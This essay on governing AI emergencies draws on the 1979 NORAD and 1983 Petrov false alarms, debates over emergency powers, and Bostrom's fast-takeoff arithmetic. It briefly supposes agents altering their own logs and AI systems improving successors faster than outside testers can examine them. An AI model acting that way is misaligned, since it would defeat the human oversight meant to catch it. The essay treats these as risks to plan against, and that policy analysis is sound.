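On 9 November 1979, computers at NORAD displayed a massive Soviet missile attack because data from a training scenario had got into the live warning system. Officers checked directly with the satellite and radar stations, found that none had detected a launch, and concluded within about six minutes that the alarm was false. During the alarm, fighters and the president's emergency command plane took off, though the president was not aboard.

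On 26 September 1983, a new Soviet satellite system reported that the United States had launched one missile and then four more. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, doubted that anyone would start a nuclear war with five missiles. He also distrusted the new system, and the ground radars had not confirmed the launches. He reported a malfunction. Sunlight reflected off clouds had triggered the alarm.

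A missile takes about half an hour to fly between the two countries, so the check in 1979 used up about a fifth of the time the president would have had to respond to a real attack. The check was obviously worth the delay. In both cases, a second source of a different kind settled the question or at least raised a strong doubt. In Wald's terms, a radar that detects no missiles supplies far more evidence than another look at the same screen.

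Petrov's role is easy to exaggerate, because his report went to superiors who could have checked it themselves, and he had no power to launch anything. We also can't tell from two false alarms how the same checks would have performed in a real attack. But the false alarms are good evidence against letting a single warning system directly trigger a drastic action.

The Americans also took some precautions before they knew the answer, such as launching fighters. The fighters took off unnecessarily, but nobody was hurt. An AI company that pauses its agents could use the time to compare their logs with records that the agents can't alter.

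### Emergency powers without an emergency

Several critics think the greater danger is giving officials the power to act quickly at all. The law professors Joshua Braver and Ilya Somin argue in the abstract of a forthcoming chapter that many American emergency powers have become "near-blank checks" that the executive can use at will (reproduced in Legal Theory Blog's *Braver & Somin on Emergency Powers*, 2026). Frazier (2026) applies this worry to AI in *The Emergency Need to Limit Emergency Powers*, arguing that fear of a catastrophe could make it normal for officials to invoke emergency powers before any emergency has happened.

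That objection is a serious problem for preparedness, because the most useful time to stop a dangerous AI system is before it does any harm, when officials have only a prediction to justify acting. A government that disliked a company, or what people were saying with its products, could make the same prediction in bad faith. Officials investigating an AI system might also want to read its users' private conversations or seize computers that belong to people who have done nothing wrong.

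The law professors Elena Chachko and Katerina Linos have defended some uses of emergency powers for good ends, though not for AI in particular. Schmidt and Kimbrell, in *Unlawful Actions for Good*, object that a good purpose doesn't make the abuse of a power lawful. Chachko and Linos reply on Notice & Comment, a blog of the *Yale Journal on Regulation*, that they propose a test for judges to apply in stable democracies. It would require active review by courts, other institutions strong enough to resist, and clear end dates for the measures.

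Their reply is convincing only where those conditions hold. The Commerce Department's order of June 2026 was largely exempt from ordinary judicial review, and Anthropic has not said that the letter set an end date. CEPA, a Washington think tank, asks of that order who decides that a threat is serious enough, on what quality of evidence, and through what process. An official could answer all three questions in advance without slowing the first response.

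Most of the proposed safeguards also take effect after the government has acted. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, suggested in 2022 that emergency declarations should lapse after about 20 days unless Congress approves them. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry recommends time limits on emergency powers and regular reports on their use. The inquiry found that relying on existing public health law in 2020 had allowed rapid action but reduced Parliament's scrutiny and confused the public.

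Time limits on orders barely slow decisions, but they need to match the pace of events. A 20-day limit would not have shortened the June order, which lasted 18 days. A limit of three or four days would make more sense for an order against a single AI model, with a judge deciding on any extension. Officials would have to use those days to put their evidence in writing.

The case for quick action is strongest when the order is narrow and temporary, such as a short pause in a company's internal test. Shutting down a service that millions of people use to work and communicate interferes with their freedom, so a court should review it sooner. Few people would accept a permanent power to monitor every user just because it might make the response to a future emergency a day faster.

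### Could anything respond to a takeoff?

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom raised the possibility of an emergency so fast that removing these delays would not help. He used "takeoff" for the time an AI system takes to go from roughly human ability to far beyond anyone's. A slow takeoff would last decades or centuries, a moderate one months or years, and a fast one minutes, hours or days. A fast takeoff would leave people little chance to deliberate, and might be over before most of them noticed anything unusual.

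In Bostrom's argument, the rate at which a system's intelligence improves equals the effort going into improving it, divided by how hard further improvement is. At first, people supply the effort. Once the AI system does most of the work, each improvement increases the effort available for the next one. Intelligence then grows exponentially if the difficulty stays the same, and can grow faster still if improvement gets easier.

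If effort rises in proportion to intelligence and difficulty falls in the same proportion, each doubling takes half as long as the one before it. If the first takes four weeks, all the later ones together take only another four weeks. The fifth takes 42 hours, less than the 60 hours the invented government at the start needed for its whole response. By then, a faster hotline or a shorter meeting would make hardly any difference.

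But the same arithmetic leaves seven and a half weeks before the fifth doubling begins. A government that noticed the first doubling could act several times before then, even with slow procedures. So the argument depends heavily on how the takeoff starts. Institutions have a chance if improvement begins gradually and people can measure it, but not if one discovery takes a system through most of the takeoff in an afternoon, unless they have already decided what to do. Progress could also slow as the easy improvements run out, or because of a shortage of computers.

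Bostrom thought that in a fast takeoff humanity's fate would depend mostly on arrangements already in place. The Progressive's *An AI Threat Looms and We Are Not Prepared* (2026) similarly calls for frameworks to be set up beforehand, because an AI catastrophe might come without clear warning. On this view, governments should decide while the warnings are still weak, and use automatic triggers for events that would move too fast for a meeting.

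If a minister still has to choose on the day, an early warning may only give everyone longer to argue. The second wave of the pandemic is a discouraging precedent. In the autumn of 2020, British governments had better data, months of experience and ample warning that infections would rise over the winter, but the warnings didn't commit them to any action. Hallett concluded that they failed to act in time, and called the repetition of earlier mistakes "inexcusable".

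A decision made beforehand would have to bind people when nothing seems wrong. For example, a law could require a developer to stop if its AI systems began improving their successors faster than outside testers could examine them. Companies would object that the systems were working well and that a foreign rival wouldn't stop. They might usually be right, since a rule triggered by weak evidence will produce many false alarms. Each false alarm would delay useful research, and nobody could be sure afterwards which halts had been necessary.
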